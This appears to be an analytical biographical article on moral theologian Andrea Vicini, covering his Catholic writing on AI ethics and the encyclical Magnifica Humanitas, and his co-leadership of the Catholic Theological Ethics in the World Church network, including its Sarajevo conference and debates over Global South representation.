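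The keywords also include "ethic of control" and "ethic of risk", terms that the American theologian Sharon Welch made known in 1990. In her account of the ethic of control, powerful people assume that acting responsibly means guaranteeing the result, and they resort to force or give up when they can't. An ethic of risk asks people to work together for justice without a guarantee of success. If Vicini uses the terms as Welch does, part of the problem with a risk score is the wish to make a defendant fully predictable, which a more accurate score would not fix.

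Defenders of these tools reasonably reply that judges guessed who would reoffend long before they had software, and that outsiders can check a score for bias much more easily than a judge's hunch. This seems a good argument for some scoring in court. It is a much weaker one for facial recognition in public places, where police could previously watch only a few people at a time and can now, in principle, identify everyone.

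The article appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 special issue of the Journal of Moral Theology whose other subjects include autonomous weapons and the effect of AI on the poor. The issue also contains a conversation among eleven scholars, including Vicini. *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Theology* (Green, Gaudet and colleagues, 2022) discusses intelligence, the body and what it means to call human beings the image of God, questions that Vicini mostly does not address in his own article.

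### Working with the Holy See

In July 2023 Vicini spoke in Milan at a meeting of Catholic research universities, which the Holy See Press Office (2023) announced as a step toward a shared document on AI in teaching and research. The program, Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore's *The Future of Catholic Universities in the AI Age* (2023), lists his talk as "AI and Catholic Universities: Striving for Formation and for the Common Good". "Formation" is the Catholic term for educating the whole person, including their character. A university that takes formation seriously has to care about how students develop by writing an essay as well as how good the essay is, and AI can provide only the essay.

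He also belongs to a research group on AI that works for the Centre for Digital Culture, part of the Vatican's Dicastery (department) for Culture and Education. The group has produced two books, and Boston College's *Pope Leo on AI* (2026) lists Vicini as a co-author of both. The first was *Encountering Artificial Intelligence: Ethical and Anthropological Investigations* (2023); in theology, anthropology is the study of what a human being is. *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2025, in a series that the group publishes with the Journal of Moral Theology. Both are group works, so a passage from either does not necessarily express Vicini's personal view. Although a Vatican department sponsors the group, the books are not official Church teaching. The Vatican issued its own note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, in January 2025.

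### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Magnificent Humanity). He signed it on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, and presented it at the Vatican ten days later alongside speakers including Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

Vicini was one of several faculty members who commented in Boston College's *Magnifica Humanitas*. He welcomed the way the pope treats AI within a broad account of human life and progress, and he listed the principles of Catholic social teaching that the pope applies to it. These include the universal destination of goods, which holds that the earth's resources exist for everyone and so limits private ownership, and subsidiarity, which holds that large institutions should leave to smaller ones whatever these can do well themselves. Vicini thought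 the main danger was that people develop and use AI in ways that increase inequity and injustice, but he ended with the hope that the challenges could become an opportunity to promote "an inclusive and comprehensive common good".

This is much more general than his 2022 article. He mentioned no particular company, technology or law, though a few sentences for a university news page leave little room for them. His colleague Sam Ransbotham, who teaches business analytics, was more specific. He said that a few companies hold unprecedented power, and that even those that agree on safety principles face commercial pressure to break them. This is a serious difficulty for an ethics of the common good, because every company could sincerely accept the principle and still race ahead for fear that the others will. One possible answer is national and international regulation, which Vicini called for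 in his essays on gene editing but not in his comment on the encyclical.

Vicini and Ransbotham spoke at the Boisi Center's panel on the encyclical at Boston College on September 22, 2026. Vicini placed the document in the tradition of *Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 text on the Church in the modern world. The Council told Catholics to engage with the world, and he concluded that theologians must therefore help assess how AI affects human dignity. He wanted this work to be collective and participatory, with particular attention to marginalized people.

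Christina McRorie, a moral theologian who spoke just before Vicini, had described the "digital sweatshops" behind AI, where people do data work in conditions that damage them psychologically and spiritually. A participatory approach would have to include these workers and would presumably give them a say in how companies organize the work, but Boston College's account of the evening includes no proposal from Vicini for how to arrange this.

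## Leading an international network of Catholic ethicists

Since 2018 Vicini has co-chaired Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church (CTEWC). Western Europeans and North Americans have long dominated the discipline, and the network tries to bring in scholars from Africa, Asia, Latin America and eastern Europe.

Vicini's Boston College colleague James Keenan SJ founded the network after a dinner in Rome in 2002. Keenan (2019) recounts in *Pursuing Ethics by Building Bridges beyond the Northern Paradigm* that he invited four ethicists from the city's two main faculties of Catholic ethics, less than a kilometer apart. At the end of the evening he learned that they had never met before, although each had taught in Rome for at least fifteen years. Ethicists in Nairobi and Manila were presumably even less likely to know each other.

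In 2003 Keenan gathered an international planning committee at Leuven, in Belgium, which chose the network's name and wrote its mission statement. The committee wanted ethicists to connect in a church "not dominated solely by a northern paradigm". Keenan uses "northern paradigm" to mean the habits of scholars in Europe and North America, who cite one another, choose the questions, assume their own methods are universal, and treat southern colleagues as visitors with an interesting local view.

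Most Catholic ethicists once trained at the Roman universities. From the 1970s, more of them took doctorates on their own continents, and each continent developed its own approach. This change was welcome, but it contributed to the problem because ethicists had fewer occasions to meet.

### What the network does

CTEWC held its first world conference in Padua in 2006, with 400 ethicists from 63 countries. Three African speakers talked about civil strife, colonialism, corruption and trade, and African women in the audience asked why none of them had mentioned AIDS, health care or women. According to CTEWC's *Who We Are*, no woman in Africa then held a doctorate in theological ethics. The network paid for eight women to earn one, and by 2019 there were about 24 African women with doctorates in the field.

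After a second world conference, at Trent in 2010, the network added a website, a monthly newsletter called *The First*, an online opinion forum and a book series with the American publisher Orbis. It also began sending unpaid visiting teachers to Manila, Bangalore and Nairobi, where the host schools house them. Between 2012 and 2016 it ran regional conferences in Nairobi, Berlin, Krakow, Bangalore and Bogotá.

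Keenan estimated in 2019 that the network had roughly 1,500 ethicists, while Boston College had counted 2,000 "ethicists and practitioners" a year earlier. Neither figure can be exact because the network has no formal membership. In June 2026, CTEWC's home page, *A Global Ethics Network Fostering Connections within the World Church*, gave figures of 80 countries, ten regional and international conferences and 56 forum contributors.

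### Committees, laptops and a book on sustainability

Vicini worked on the Trent congress, which drew about 600 ethicists from 72 countries. His curriculum vitae lists a 2010 article, "The Account of History and Missing Voices," and a 2011 article about the congress.

By early 2012 he sat on the network's planning and development committees. Boston College credits him with leading a successful campaign to buy laptops for the eight African doctoral students. The project was modest, but students writing dissertations far from a large library need computers more than most. By June 2013 he headed the development committee, according to Keenan's *Berlin 2013*, and he helped host a small meeting in Berlin of nine ethicists from western Europe and eight from the east.

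His largest intellectual contribution to the network before 2018 was *Just Sustainability* (2015), the third volume in the Orbis series, which he edited with Christiana Peppard of Fordham University. Each book after the first was supposed to have two editors from different continents. Vicini is Italian and Peppard American, so they fit the rule by origin, although both were working in the northeastern United States.

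The book's premise, in the words of Garratt Publishing's *Just Sustainability*, is that "any viable path to sustainability must also be just". Peppard and Vicini define justice broadly, to include fairness to future generations and respect for ecosystems. A mine that supplies metal for clean energy could fail this standard if it poisoned the river its neighbors drink from or left their grandchildren to pay for the cleanup.

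According to a review by Cloutier, an American moral theologian, the book has 28 essays in three parts. The first part describes local problems, including mining in sub-Saharan Africa, salt in Micronesia's water supplies and industrial farming in North America. The second deals with the economic and political structures behind such problems, and the third with theology. The editors imposed no common approach, but Cloutier found that the opening essays tend to recommend the same three things: changes in how people live, reform of economic structures, and more regard for the value of nature in itself.

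Cloutier thought the theological essays were the strongest. He particularly admired Denis Edwards's, which places humans within a community of creatures centered on God, rather than putting either humans or nature at the center. His main criticism was that many essays are short and follow a simple pattern of naming a problem, pointing to its structural causes and applying a tool of analysis. He also thought Catholic ethicists still needed to do more to connect particular environmental problems with the theology.

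This is a weakness, though the format makes it hard to avoid. An editor who wants contributors from six continents in under 300 pages has to keep each essay short. The book also contains little about how indigenous peoples themselves understand the land, which is surprising given Vicini's time in Chiapas. One essay does describe how logging and mining displaced indigenous Filipinos.

### Sarajevo, 2018

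Keenan and his co-chair Linda Hogan, of Trinity College Dublin, chose Sarajevo for the third worldwide conference because it was in neither the industrialized North nor the Global South. The city was also recovering from a siege and had a Muslim majority and 40% unemployment. The conference covered climate change, its effects on migrants and other marginalized people, and the failures of political leaders.

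Kristin Heyer, an American ethicist, designed the program, and Vicini handled recruitment and travel. The auditorium held only 450, so the organizers had to invite participants individually. Bosnia had few consulates outside Europe, and Vicini processed more than 100 visas with help from a local ethicist and the Bosnian foreign ministry. All but one were granted. He also found housing for 260 people, and the network paid for 238 to fly in.

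At the opening, Vicini reported that 422 theological ethicists, 140 of them women, had come from 78 countries. He announced that participants from the Global South were in the majority for the first time, with 253 to the North's 169.

Vicini's North consisted of western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and Israel, so his southern majority apparently included the 46 participants from central and eastern Europe. Without them, the South had 207 people, just under half of the participants.

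The change since Trent also came mostly from having fewer northern participants. Heyer said that 400 of the participants at Trent were from western Europe or the United States, which leaves about 200 from everywhere else. At Sarajevo the organizers brought in far fewer people from the North and only somewhat more from the South, which seems a fair way to divide 450 places.

Keenan announced in his welcome speech that he and Hogan were stepping down. Heyer stayed on as co-chair, and Vicini and Shaji George Kochuthara, a Carmelite priest from India, joined her. Keenan remained on the planning committee.

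Heyer, Keenan and Vicini then edited the main conference papers as *Building Bridges in Sarajevo* (2019). Vicini's chapter is a four-page account of who came and how. On one panel, younger scholars from each region described how their methods had changed. The Europeans said that the older language of autonomy was giving way to a more relational and social view of human rights. Vicini had been arguing for a similar shift in genetics since 1999.

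### The argument about who was missing

The sharpest published criticism came from the American theologian Charles Camosy, who did not attend but interviewed Heyer and Anna Floerke Scheid of Marquette University for *Meeting brought theologians from different backgrounds to Sarajevo* (Camosy, 2018). He repeated a joke by the moral theologian Charles Curran, a speaker at the conference, that the network was really "Catholic Ethics in the World Church at Boston College". He had also heard that no talk or panel dealt with abortion. He argued that Catholics in the Global South tend to hold quite different views on abortion, euthanasia and marriage from white academics in the North, so a conference that avoids these subjects may not represent them.

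Heyer replied that an international committee had chosen the themes and speakers and asked for papers on politics and climate. She recalled that abortion came up in two of the main addresses and that many of the posters dealt with bioethics or sexual ethics. Scheid added that southern scholars were the majority and repeatedly raised the education of women and dialogue between religions.

Scheid is right that nobody should expect African or Asian ethicists to talk mainly about abortion. But a majority by country does not fully answer Camosy's criticism, because the organizers chose whom to invite and senior scholars nominated the younger participants. Networks that recruit this way tend to find people who think like their members. Keenan wrote that the planners had looked for voices from everywhere "instead of attending to political diversity", and he conceded that some participants may have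 wanted more of it. The criticism therefore applies partly to Vicini's work, since he oversaw recruitment, though he was carrying out a policy that the whole committee had set.

### Munich, Boston and the three chairs

The new chairs called a planning meeting in Munich for October 11–13, 2019, with a small group from the network's five regions. To help decide what to do next, they had commissioned a Catholic research center to survey members. Keenan found it hard to justify another conference that required 600 international flights, and he hoped regular online discussion groups, or "virtual tables", could replace some of the travel.

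Within five months the pandemic had stopped most international travel anyway. The tables now exist. One of them, described in CTEWC's *VT Populism* (2025), compares how populists use Christianity in Mexico, the United States, Europe and the Philippines, and Hinduism in India.

The network also gained a second outlet for books, the Journal of Moral Theology, which publishes the series *Global Theological Ethics* with CTEWC. Vicini's collections on public health and cancer were the first two volumes in the series. The journal puts its volumes online for free, which matters to readers in poorer countries, since *Just Sustainability* cost $42 in paperback. In June 2025 the journal published Vicini, Landrigan and Bullock's *Front Matter, CTEWC Book Series vol. 7* (2025), the opening pages of a further volume.

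Vicini's duties are still largely practical. CTEWC's *Planning Committee* lists him as responsible for the programs for visiting and virtual professors and the Enrico Dolazza Travel Fellowship. The fellowship pays for scholars' flights to teach, speak or do research abroad, and favors work in the Global South or by people from it. It does not cover visas or domestic trips. CTEWC's *Enrico Dolazza Travel Fellowship* lists thirteen recipients between June 2022 and July 2025, seven of them in 2023.

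About 50 ethicists met at Boston College on July 17–19, 2025. They spent much of the time in small groups, using "spiritual conversation," a method familiar from Pope Francis's synod, a worldwide consultation on how the Church makes decisions. Everyone speaks in turn while the others listen, and then the group discusses what it has heard. Their topics included migration, climate change, political radicalization and social media.

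Exaudi's *Discerning Paths of Hope for a More Just World* quotes Vicini praising the "enormous generosity" of the participants, especially those from outside the United States, and their "courage and dedication". He did not explain why he mentioned courage, but he may have been thinking of the difficulty of entering the country, because the American government had banned or restricted travel from 19 countries the month before.

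Exaudi, a Catholic news service, calls Vicini and Heyer members of the network's "Global Committee" without mentioning that they are chairs. It also names Antonio Autiero of Germany and Pablo Blanco of Argentina as members. The name almost certainly refers to the planning committee and distinguishes it from the regional committees. Keenan announced at the meeting that North America now had a regional committee, the fifth. CTEWC's *Contact Us* still listed Heyer, Kochuthara and Vicini as co-chairs in June 2026.

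### The northern center

Leaders of the network have given conflicting accounts of how much it has changed the field. In 2018 Heyer said that CTEWC had transformed the field, so that scholars now assume they should engage with work from outside the United States and western Europe. Keenan went further and wrote that nobody would now publish a volume on any ethical theme without engaging the Global South. Yet Hogan and Heyer (2019), in *Beyond a Northern Paradigm*, wrote that Christian ethics "continues to be dominated" by northern scholars, their concerns and their methods.

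The more cautious view is probably right. Keenan's evidence is that more than 150 people contributed to the first six books in the network's series. This shows that CTEWC publishes southern authors, but not that anyone else reads or cites them. A session that Heyer reported on in 2016 suggested better places to look: footnotes, guest lecture invitations, and course titles.

A show of hands at Sarajevo also points to the cautious view. After Curran's joke, Keenan asked people where they had studied for their doctorates. Scheid found the variety inspiring, because many had trained outside Boston College. But every school she named was in Rome, Belgium or the United States. CTEWC's address is the Boston College Theology Department, which Vicini chairs, and two of the network's three chairs teach there.

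Including southern scholars may not be enough if they have to argue in northern terms. Lúcás Chan, a member of the planning committee who died in 2015, had asked whether people who connect traditions dilute the southern one to make it fit. Catholic Moral Theology's *The Vocation of the Theologian in 2018* (2018) records a similar challenge at Sarajevo, where SimonMary Aihiokhai asked Curran to think beyond Thomas Aquinas. That challenge is awkward for Vicini too, because the common good, his main principle, reached Catholic ethics largely through Aristotle and Aquinas.

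The network also has gaps in its scholarship. Hargaden (2025), in *Theological Ethics for a Global Church*, reviewed this work before the Boston meeting and found flourishing work on social and ecological ethics and growing interest in race, gender and technology, but much less on capitalism, secularism and justice within the Church.

The 25th anniversary of CTEWC's Leuven meeting falls in 2028. Exaudi mentions a celebration but gives no place or program for it. CTEWC's *Pre-Register for the First African, Latin American & Caribbean Regional Conference, 2027* announces a meeting at the University of Ghana on July 21–24, 2027, where scholars from the three regions will discuss ethics from their own intellectual traditions. In Boston, Theresa Kiragu, the African representative, had called for this kind of exchange. It would let ethicists in Accra and Bogotá work together directly, without a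 northern university as the host.
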